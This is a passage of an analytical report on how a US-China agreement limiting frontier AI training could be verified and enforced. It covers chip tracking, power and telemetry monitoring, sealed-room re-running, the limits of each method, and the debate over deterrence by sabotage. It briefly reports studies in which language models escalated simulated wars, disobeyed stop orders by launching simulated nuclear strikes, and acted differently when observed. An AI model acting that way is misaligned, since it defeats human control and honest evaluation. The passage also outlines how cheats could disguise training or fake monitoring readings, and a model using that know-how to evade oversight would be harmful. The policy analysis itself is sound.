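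A training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is probably too high to be useful, since most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 reportedly used less. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of the models that worry people, but a violator could then cross it in the same time with a cluster a tenth of the size.

The methods available differ mainly in how much access they require.

| Method | What it can detect | Access needed | Readiness |
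|---|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Large sites, with their power and cooling | None | In use |
| Chip register | Chips missing from the declared total | Factory, sales and shipping records | Possible, after a first count of existing chips |
| Inspection | Chips added to or removed from a declared site | Entry to the building | Possible now |
| Records of chip use | Computing time that declared work does not explain | Logs, or sensors close to the chips | Laboratory demonstrations |
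| Partial re-running | Work that differs from the declaration | Network devices and a sealed room on site | Early pilots |
| Hardware that attests to its own use | Forbidden work on any chip that has it | Modified or newly made chips | Needs years of development |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that the person knows about | Contact with staff | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### Finding the chips and the buildings

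Governments can use national technical means without anyone's permission. Cooling equipment best distinguishes a data centre from other buildings, and permits and company documents can reveal who owns it. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement methods, Epoch AI used public sources to trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide to the companies that own them. However, the buildings it identified held only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI had concentrated on large, visible sites, and intelligence agencies presumably know more. Still, the 4.5 million chips without a known owner could fill about 350 clusters of 12,700 chips each.

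Small sites are the main weakness of this method. The survey cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine one by one. A 1.65-megawatt site is harder to tell from an ordinary building, and there are many more candidates to check. The estimate also leaves out disguised data centres.

An agreement could make this kind of monitoring easier. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Ten clauses prohibit interference with national technical means and seven prohibit concealment, all in treaties between two parties. The United States and China could copy these clauses, which cost little and don't require either country to let inspectors into its buildings.

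Outsiders could also help check compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, keeps a database of news reports, scientific papers and company announcements and updates it twice a day. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) rates a similar database for AI as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. It would be less useful for detecting a military project in a closed country, which publishes little.

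Many specialists would rather track chips than search for data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, whereas a cheat could put a data centre almost anywhere and connect several small ones so that they act as one. A register would track each chip from the factory to the data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, would also register the factories and data centres.

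If the parties could account for every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. But that first count would have to be extremely accurate, because an error of 0.1 percent in a total of 20.2 million is about 20,000 chips, more than the hidden cluster needs. Krawec rates hardware inventories low because no international body has the power to demand them. That objection is weaker in an agreement between two governments, since each can compel its own companies to report.

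Inspectors could start immediately, according to Scher and Thiergart. They would count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure none left. They could also check the cabling. For example, an owner might connect 128 chips closely to each other and give the group an outside link fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a larger training run. On the assumptions above, such a group could do about 10²⁴ operations in six months, a hundredth of the threshold. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement without seeing any code.

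Long-term on-site inspection has a precedent in the INF Treaty, under which thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. An AI inspectorate would have trouble recruiting people who understand the software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors might need such expertise to work out what the chips are doing, though not to count them.

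### Checking what known chips are doing

In compute accounting, the owner of a data centre could keep a ledger of all the work its chips do, then show that too little computing time remains for a forbidden run. In the example, the run would take about 56 million chip-hours (12,700 chips for 4,380 hours). A data centre with 20,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours in six months, so its owner could rule out the run by accounting for a little over a third of them. The secretariat has to look at the national total because a cheat could spread the run across many sites. A country with a million chips has 4.4 billion chip-hours in the same period. The forbidden run would take only 1.3 percent of that, so the country would have to account for nearly 99 percent.

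An owner could falsify the ledger, so researchers have looked for physical evidence to check it against. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the electric current flowing to a chip with a probe that the chip's software cannot influence. The 930 five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. A classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on.

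An accuracy of 97 percent would still mean many mistakes in a large data centre. If a monitoring system wrongly flagged 3 percent of permitted jobs, a site running 10,000 such jobs a month would produce 300 false alarms. Random errors would tend to cancel out over the thousands of recordings from a long training run, but errors that a cheat caused deliberately would not. Gargiulo made another 680 recordings of attempts to disguise training as inference, and describes them as a first look at the problem, not a full test of what an adversary could do.

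*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) includes a larger share of disguised work and uses readings that chips already produce about their own activity. Its data cover 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, 40 inference workloads and 19 others. A classifier learned from more than 1,400 records to recognise training with high accuracy. This approach needs no probe, but a chip's owner may be able to fake the readings.

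*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tested power monitoring on five loads that were not training, and all five were classified as training. A power meter can show that a site's activity has the pattern of a training run, but not that the site is producing a model. Power readings therefore seem more useful for deciding which sites to investigate than for proving a breach. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) addresses the narrower task of comparing a chip's current with the work its owner has declared.

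Stronger evidence would come from repeating some of the work. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way to do this in existing data centres:

1. Simple devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of chips. They turn it into hashes, short codes that don't reveal the data but would no longer match if anyone changed it.
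2. The hashes go to the other government, while the owner keeps the data.
3. The other government later picks some of the hashes at random. The owner must bring the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
4. Separate computers, one trusted by each government and one by a third party, run the declared work again and compare the results.
5. Only a short verdict leaves the room.

The owner cannot know in advance which pieces of work the inspectors will pick. If a fraction p of the work breaks the rules and inspectors check n random samples, their chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of catching a breach, they would need 300 samples if it affected 1 percent of the work and 3,000 if it affected 0.1 percent. The number of samples needed does not increase with the size of the data centre. In the country with a million chips, where the forbidden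 run takes up 1.3 percent of computing time, 300 samples would expose it with a probability of about 98 percent. These calculations assume that every unit of computing time is equally likely to be sampled and that re-running the work always exposes a false declaration, and they cover only declared chips.

False alarms are also a problem, because different chips round numbers slightly differently and an honest result may not match when somebody repeats the computation. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that software can predict and reproduce this rounding exactly. Other faults could still cause false alarms. If one honest sample in 10,000 failed, 3,000 checks would have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya therefore wants the two governments to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, so that a faulty component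 does not cause the treaty to collapse.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related method, which measures how well the output leaving a group of chips can be predicted from permitted work. The better the prediction, the less information from secret work a cheat could hide in that output. The method does not require either side to trust the other's hardware.

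Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that network taps at the boundary of a data centre would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's own cost. They are best at confirming that chips said to be serving customers are doing so. Declared training runs are harder to check because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data inside the building. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample this internal traffic, and internal taps would probably take longer to introduce, which is a drawback for an agreement about training.

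Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They show mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the data behind it. They are still slow. In one demonstration, a chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

Hardware could also report how AI chips are used. Aarne and Petrie describe an extra processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case, that produces verifiable reports of the chip's use. An international body would supervise production and take apart a random sample of finished devices. If it tested one device in every thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. Anyone who needed 12,700 compromised devices to cheat would almost certainly be caught, provided that the examiners could recognise a compromised device.

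Rival governments might not trust a shared computer to check compliance, because its chips could be secretly sabotaged. Cankaya cites a demonstration in which researchers sabotaged a chip by slightly changing its material, without adding circuitry, which even an electron microscope could hardly detect. Nuclear specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. Cankaya's system therefore has each government rely on its own computers.

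China also has political reasons for distrust. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) reports that Nvidia was rebuked in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. A processor that only reports on a chip should be easier for Beijing to accept than one that can also switch it off.

### People who know about a breach

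All these technical methods are hard to apply to an undeclared data centre. But a site with 12,700 chips needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work as three separate layers of verification. The first two are simple, have precedents and need little preparation. How well they work depends on how many people know about the breach, how loyal those people are and how well they lie.

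The Soviet biological weapons programme is evidence both for and against relying on insiders to expose violations. A defector revealed the programme's scale, but only 14 years after the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention. An AI agreement could improve on this by giving staff a confidential way to report violations and protecting them from their own governments. That protection would be hard to guarantee in China, and if AI agents take over more of the engineering, fewer people would know enough to report anything.

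### How ready the methods are

The main estimates of readiness differ partly because they measure different things. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, covers which agreements states could verify at once and which after five years of serious effort.

| | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 2025 | 2025 | June 2026 |
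| Can rivals verify rules on data centres now? | No | Partly, through people and intelligence | Not yet, as the design is untested |
| Time needed | A few years, up to five | No date, but substantial research first | Weeks or months to install |
| What is missing | Special hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre | Chip features and sensors that a state cannot circumvent | Secure installation, protection against hidden signals, a way to settle disputed faults |

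Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could train across scattered sites with little loss of efficiency, that methods would improve rapidly, and that an agreement might have to cover even secret military uses. These deliberately pessimistic assumptions make their conclusion that compliance could be checked in five years' time more convincing, though it depends on governments making the effort.

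Cankaya gives weeks or months as a requirement for the system once it exists, not as a forecast of when it will exist. Cankaya presents the paper as a working draft and invites specialists to find its mistakes. The proposal assumes that existing suppliers can provide the parts, and its target cost is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent.

Some verification tools are now in trials. In the summer of 2026, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, described the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, was operating test racks that a government-funded team was trying to defeat, and the team was publishing the failures too. These trials are far smaller than a national network of data centres. In June, the US government still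 held that the tools were too immature to support a treaty, according to Free Times.

Scher and Thiergart point out that giving inspectors access can often replace advanced technology. Two governments that let inspectors stay in each other's data centres, read the logs and question the staff could verify a great deal with existing tools. The advanced methods are needed because neither government wants to allow that much access. Any estimate of when verification will be ready therefore depends on how much each side is willing to reveal, as well as on engineering.

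Using several methods together should help. If each of six layers had an even chance of catching a breach, and their failures were independent, a violator would escape all six once in 64 attempts on average. Baker and colleagues call their layers largely independent, which is reasonable for, say, a power sensor and a whistleblower. It is less reasonable for whistleblowers, interviews and spies, because a government that keeps a project secret from its own people defeats all three at once.

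Chinese and Western researchers are at least working on the problem together. In late November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, set out three approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that the methods vary in maturity and that the US and China need jointly trusted research before they can agree on any arrangement.

### What a compute threshold misses

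Even a perfect count of operations would not measure capability, because better training methods can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, the hidden cluster needed to match today's run of 10²⁶ FLOP would shrink from 12,700 chips to about 4,200 in one year and 1,400 in two. The parties could lower the threshold to keep up, but each reduction would bring more legitimate work under monitoring and make hidden sites harder to find.

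Compliance is also hard to check when computation is spread over several sites. Daley treats this as a problem of accounting and attribution, because each site might look harmless and belong to a different firm or country. The agreement would need a rule for when several pieces of work count as one run. Scher and Thiergart think monitors may have to cover even fairly small data centres, since a state that breaks the agreement would have good reason to divide up the work.

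Models can also improve without a new training run. Some solve harder problems when they use more computing power on each answer, and developers can connect many copies into a team. A ceiling on training would limit neither method. Extending it to inference would bring ordinary commercial use under supervision, and inspectors could still learn little about the purpose of the computing from its amount.

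Finished models are even harder to control. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive, and someone who copies them can skip the training run that monitors were watching for. The best protection Scher and Thiergart suggest is to keep the weights inside a data centre and monitor it closely, which does not help with open-weight models.

For offensive AI, the most serious gap in verification may be that a permitted model can be used for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya calls the hardest violation to detect. Re-running a computation can confirm which model produced an output, but someone must still judge whether the output was part of an attack. AI inspectors could read the samples in the sealed room and report only a verdict, but a cheat might deceive them. Cyberattacks would be hard to judge because defenders may also have good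 reason to write exploits.

### Proving what a military model will do

Rules about how a military system behaves are even harder to verify. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this problem with one that inspectors solved under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from each. A model's weights give off no comparable signal to show whether the model will escalate a conflict or obey an order to stop.

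Another option is to test the model. In one study, researchers put five language models in charge of simulated countries, and all five showed a tendency to escalate, sometimes suddenly. A later study of twelve newer models found that some disobeyed orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes. Simulations with general-purpose models are weak evidence of how a purpose-built weapon would behave. But they show why a few good test results would not reassure a rival, particularly as some models behave differently when they appear to be under observation.

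A drone's owner could replace its software even after a reliable test, and an inspector who examined the drone closely enough to rule this out would learn how to defeat it. Harack and colleagues therefore rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. An agreement could cover declared training runs much more easily, but neither government would learn from monitoring them what the other's drones will do.

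### How much verification is enough

No method can guarantee that cheating will be detected, so governments have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same decision in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

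Neither number, three visits or seven, came from the science. Suppose, with invented figures, that there were 50 suspicious tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors choosing at random would have a 6 percent chance of finding it with three visits and a 14 percent chance with seven. If ten of the 50 were secret tests, the chances of finding at least one would rise to 50 and 81 percent. Seven visits would be more likely to catch a test than three, but the calculation doesn't show whether a 50 percent chance is enough to deter a government from testing, or whether the benefit of extra visits outweighs the added opportunities for spying. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

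Political opponents could exploit the remaining doubt. A state can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Critics of the nuclear test ban emphasised how well this might work, while supporters emphasised how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, expects the same argument over AI. Opponents could present each imaginable way of cheating as proof that the whole agreement was unverifiable, and some of their objections would be sound.

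Negotiators of an AI agreement would face their own version of the dispute over three or seven inspections. One government might insist on being able to detect a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP while the other offered only enough access to detect one of 10²⁶. They would also have to agree on how quickly monitors should be able to detect cheating. If monitors had a 20 percent chance each month of finding a hidden cluster, they would have about a 74 percent chance of finding it within six months, but only 49 percent within three. Engineers can estimate these chances, but whether they are adequate depends on what a cheat could gain, which governments have to judge. A modest monthly chance can deter a government with little to gain, but even certain detection might not deter one that expects a decisive lead.

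This judgement is the last of three warnings that Daley takes from arms control. The first, which follows Coe and Vaynman, is that evidence of compliance usually reveals other secrets too. The second is that better monitoring can also improve spying. A series of simple compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to consider what a rival could learn from the same data years later, with better AI.

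Daley's main claim is that these difficulties make each other worse. When one side limits access because it fears spying, opponents of the agreement in the other country can use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter verification. That requires more intrusive access, which increases the fear of spying. A more powerful monitoring tool can therefore make an agreement less likely.

The cycle can also reverse, because each side has to accept whatever it demands of the other and so has a reason to keep its demands moderate, as the United States found in the INF negotiations. This reason is weaker when the two sides have different amounts to hide, as the United States and China might if one had a large lead.

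Daley proposes to slow the cycle with what he calls filterability, which means that an inspected government should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on without taking the monitors' word for it. Cankaya's system is meant to make this possible by letting only hashes and short verdicts leave the data centre and giving the owner a copy of everything that does. It could still leak a little information, since a dishonest device might signal by failing on purpose. No such system could limit what intelligence agencies learn from other sources.

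Daley also wants the two sides to test verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden, with funding disclosed and independent teams repeating the results. The nuclear precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI changes too quickly for that timetable, so he suggests short testing cycles that agencies, laboratories and chipmakers in each country could begin separately and revise as the technology changes.

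## Responding to a breach

Breakout time is how long a violator needs to get from compliance to a usable prohibited capability. Warning time is how much of that time remains when the other side notices the breach. A government that detects a rival's forbidden training run, for example, must confirm the evidence, choose a response and make it work within the warning time to keep the rival from benefiting.

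Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ FLOP and the violator again uses H100 chips at half their capacity. The run takes about 76,000 chip-months, so the breakout time in months is 76,000 divided by the number of chips. Suppose also that the rival needs three months to respond: one to confirm the breach, one to decide, and one for the measure to take effect. The detection times are also invented.

| How the violator breaks the limit | Breakout time | Rival notices after | Warning time | Result of a three-month response |
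|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,700 hidden chips | 6 months | 2 months | 4 months | One month to spare |
| 38,000 hidden chips | 2 months | 1 month | 1 month | Two months late |
| 100,000 declared chips, after expelling inspectors | 23 days | No delay | 23 days | More than two months late |

In the last case, the response comes too late even with perfect detection, so better sensors would not help. The parties would have to respond faster or hold fewer chips. Breakout time also depends on the weapon, since a trained model might yield working cyberattacks within weeks, while drones have to be manufactured.

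Aarne and Petrie model how much a head start is worth. They give a lasting agreement a value of 1, victory in a race a value of U, and defeat or a shared catastrophe 0. If d is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that whoever breaks away first wins a race that doesn't, both sides prefer to keep the agreement when

**U(1 − d)w < 1.**

If victory is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and a race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as a cheater's chance of winning, assuming no catastrophe, is below 74 percent. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50 percent, because the other side can start racing almost at the same time. If victory is worth twice as much as the agreement, the limit drops to 56 percent, and even a small head start makes cheating worthwhile. The model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe.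 Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, so cheating is more tempting than the model suggests.

Some agreements would only monitor chips, while others would use hardware to block forbidden work. With blocking, a government that secretly learned to defeat the locks could race ahead while its rival's chips were still locked. Under monitoring alone, the rival could resume the work at once.

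### Responses from a private challenge to an attack

| Response | What makes the threat believable | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Private challenge | It costs little and embarrasses nobody in public | The violator learns what its rival can see, and hides it better |
| More inspection | The agreement already gives a right to demand it | The violator uses up the warning time by arguing about access |
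| Loss of market or chip access | The violator cannot replace the goods, and the penalty starts automatically | Chips already delivered keep working, and suppliers lose sales |
| Matching the rival's programme | The complying side has kept the staff and chips to do it | A false alarm restarts the race |
| Sabotage | The attacker has broken into such systems before | The developer recovers quickly, or the damage spreads to hospitals and banks |
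| Military attack | The attacker has the forces, and fears the project more than a war | Nuclear war |

Mild responses are the most credible but often the slowest to work. A diplomat can deliver a challenge in a day, but the dispute that follows can last years, as it did when the United States and Russia argued over one missile. More inspection is the best response to an honest mistake. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a government caught cheating could also rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time, though the discovery of one secret data centre would lead others to suspect there were more.

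Economic penalties can become less effective if each one needs a new political decision. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided this with a "snapback" rule. If one party complained, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025 and the sanctions came back, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI agreement could copy the rule, but 30 days is longer than the shortest breakout time in the example, and cutting off chip sales would do little to stop a breakout already under way.

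A government can respond to a rival's breach by resuming the restricted work itself. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this kind of matching is the punishment that sustains cooperation. The threat is credible because a government that has lost confidence in an agreement usually wants to resume anyway. However, matching does not stop the violator, and the threat is weaker when it comes from a country with a ninth of its rival's compute.

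### The proposal to deter by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a system of deterrence that relies on the harsher responses. Under this system, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tried to reach superintelligence alone would expect its rivals to disable the project before it was finished. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which threatens retaliation after a nuclear attack, but MAIM threatens to make the project fail, an approach strategists call deterrence by denial.

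The proposal is partly a prediction. Its supporters think powerful states will sabotage such projects anyway, because no government would wait quietly while a rival gained the power to destroy it. To make this sabotage safer, they want states to discuss the limits in advance and escalate in steps. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that no wary government would accept a halt in development without a way to stop violators, so the threat of sabotage could help make an agreement possible.

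A state can sabotage a rival's AI project only if it can observe it. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could observe enough, because frontier data centres are large and give off a lot of heat, most AI companies have lax security, and fully automated AI research would, by most forecasts, take months or years to produce superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than this. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that even developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that they keep improving models after training. A foreign spy would know less than they do. MIRI also finds the reasoning circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals admit inspectors, but without inspectors a government would not know when to carry out the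 threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt their proposal. That is true, but it doesn't show that the threat would work. Spies could also find the project and misjudge it. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney notes that influential people in China are more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might watch an American project closely and still be surprised by the result.

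Critics also doubt that sabotage would disable a project. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that the MIRI analysis describes, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware that is hard to move underground, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

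How reliable sabotage has to be depends on what else the racer stands to lose. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the RAND Corporation, object that a country that halts its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. It might as well try. Suppose success is worth G, sabotage works with probability s, and a sabotaged racer loses L more than it would have lost by stopping. Racing pays if (1 − s)G > sL, so deterrence requires

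**s > G/(G + L).**

If a racer would gain 10 by winning and lose 1 if sabotaged, sabotage has to work more than 91 percent of the time to deter it. The requirement falls to 50 percent only if the racer risks losing as much as it could gain. This supports MIRI's conclusion that sabotage alone is too weak, and that states would end up threatening wider attacks, which are much more dangerous.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a country that races anyway, because that country would have to spend money on protecting its data centres and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. A delay can also be valuable. In the case of the 38,000 hidden chips, if sabotage immediately set the violator back three months, a response that would have come two months too late would come with a month to spare. But this argument supports sabotage as a way to gain time,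 which is a weaker claim than that the threat would deter the attempt.

The proposal's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human help. MIRI considers this far too late to react. Developers also approach it gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Anthropic's models already write most of its new code, and no rival has treated that as a reason to strike. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at producing advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, although that would delay some of AI's benefits.

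Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is imperfect because everyone would know if the grid had failed, whereas experts could argue for months about whether a laboratory's research had become fully automated.

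The hardest part would be keeping a sabotage campaign under control. MAIM's supporters want it to escalate in steps, from covert interference to open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so that the racing state has several chances to stop. Rehman and colleagues fear that bad intelligence would lead to premature attacks, and call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that description better fits a bid for total dominance, and compare sabotage to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, and that an attack on data centres could look like an attack on a country's whole economy and armed forces.

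In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also criticises the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja report that he and Delaney doubt whether victims could identify the attacker or would reliably retaliate. They reply that MAIM needs neither, because the risk of failure is a deterrent no matter who causes the failure. That may work for deterrence by denial, but the escalation ladder depends on victims knowing who attacked them. If engineers think a data centre fire was an accident, they won't take it as a warning from Beijing.

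Delaney estimates the odds with America as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that China would then delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three, and so of the proposal working, is about 25 percent. These are personal judgements, but Delaney takes the proposal seriously.

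### Promises from a country in the lead

Rivals would sabotage a leader because they fear what it will do, so the leader could try to reduce that fear. Patell and Guest ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) how the United States could credibly promise not to threaten other states' survival, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The United States would still build the capability and would restrain only its use. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss the idea, saying that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from American assurances.

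In Patell and Guest's model, a rival cannot tell whether the leader is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive leader would gain V by exploiting its dominance but lose m as a penalty for breaking its promise, so the promise holds it back only if m is at least V. Ordinary penalties, such as a damaged reputation, are unlikely to be that large, and dominance would shrink them further because other states could do little to punish the leader. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, which arises because governments change and the same people may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

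A leading country might make its promise of restraint credible by putting up a deposit that it recovers only if it keeps the promise. This is more promising than spending money up front, which doesn't prove good intentions because an aggressive country would pay just as willingly. It gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early attack. For a deposit, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its word, the host could seize or destroy them. But a deposit large enough to matter might be politically impossible, and a country able to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back by force.

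Patell and Guest consider several technical guarantees. One is a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack, but both sides would have reason to deceive its sensors, and rivals would have to check that the rest of the arsenal had the same limits. A lock that disables a missile over certain territory would be simpler, because it would depend only on the missile's location. Another guarantee is to make AI models refuse to help overthrow foreign governments. Nobody can yet make models refuse reliably, and a restricted model might still help to build an unrestricted successor or invent something that others could use as a weapon. A further guarantee would automatically cut power to military data centres after an American first strike, but a false alarm could disarm the country in a crisis.

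Some steps need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its models should behave, and give Congress more control over covert action and the first use of force. The details of such laws matter. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so a quick strike by machines might have escaped it. The government might also resist such limits. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, it refused to accept even the company's limits on what its models would do for the armed forces.

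Patell and Guest think an American promise not to destroy a rival's independence is least credible when the rival is sure that America will achieve dominance and wants to use it. They expect real rivals to be less certain, so the promise need not be fully convincing. Suppose a rival sees a 40 percent chance that AI can confer dominance at all, a 50 percent chance that America would get it first, and a 50 percent chance that America would then destroy the rival's independence. Together, these give the rival a 10 percent chance of losing its independence. If a preventive war were sure to succeed and would do 8 percent as much harm to the rival as losing its independence, war would look worthwhile. If a promise lowered only the chance that America would use its dominance this way, from 50 to 25 percent, the overall risk would fall to 5 percent and war would no longer make sense. The promise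 might need to last only until the rival caught up.

Delaney is more doubtful that anything the United States said beforehand could bind it afterwards. But he points out that crushing China could still harm a dominant United States, which would lose trade and might risk some of its cities. A leading country's interests may therefore reassure a rival more than its promises do.

### Hedges that make cheating less harmful

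A government can also prepare for both deterrence and promises to fail. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience, mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The Institute for Progress (IFP) also recommends investing in resilience, and wants intelligence agencies to monitor foreign compute without waiting for an agreement.

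Resilience can help an agreement last by reducing what a cheater can gain. In Aarne and Petrie's model, with U = 1.5 and d = 10 percent, a first mover with an 80 percent chance of winning would break the agreement. If better defences cut that chance to 70 percent, the first mover would do better to comply.

Cyber defence is the most urgent hedge, and much of it is routine. Organisations can install patches promptly, require a second proof of identity at login and keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. These measures stop many simple attacks, whether a person or an AI system carries them out, and the backups speed up recovery from attacks that succeed. They offer less protection against a state that has secretly trained a much stronger model, because the state could use it to exploit flaws that nobody has patched yet.

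Biological preparedness would similarly limit the harm from an AI-designed disease, whether it came from a cheating government, a terrorist group or an accident. It includes monitoring sewage for unfamiliar pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and being able to produce vaccines quickly. People would still fall ill before a vaccine was ready, but an attack would be less useful to a government that hoped to cripple its rival.

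A country that keeps its research capacity can resume work if its rival cheats. When the United States ratified the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, its military chiefs insisted on keeping the weapons laboratories active and staying ready to resume atmospheric tests. Without those safeguards, the treaty might have had much less support in Washington. An AI agreement could likewise let each side keep a research team and a reserve of chips.

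The same reserve would shorten its owner's breakout time, so a rival might see it as preparation to cheat. The earlier example suggests a limit of about 25,000 chips if the other side would notice a breach at once and need three months to respond. Better training methods would lower that limit every year. Inspectors would have to be able to count the reserve, since a hidden one would be indistinguishable from a violation.

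Hardening data centres causes more suspicion than patching software. A bunker protects against sabotage by criminals and terrorists, but it would also protect a forbidden project, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that rivals could treat such hardening as a drastic escalation. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM might even want American companies to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that China could see and disrupt their work. Reassuring China this way would carry a serious risk, because the same gaps would make the models easier to steal.

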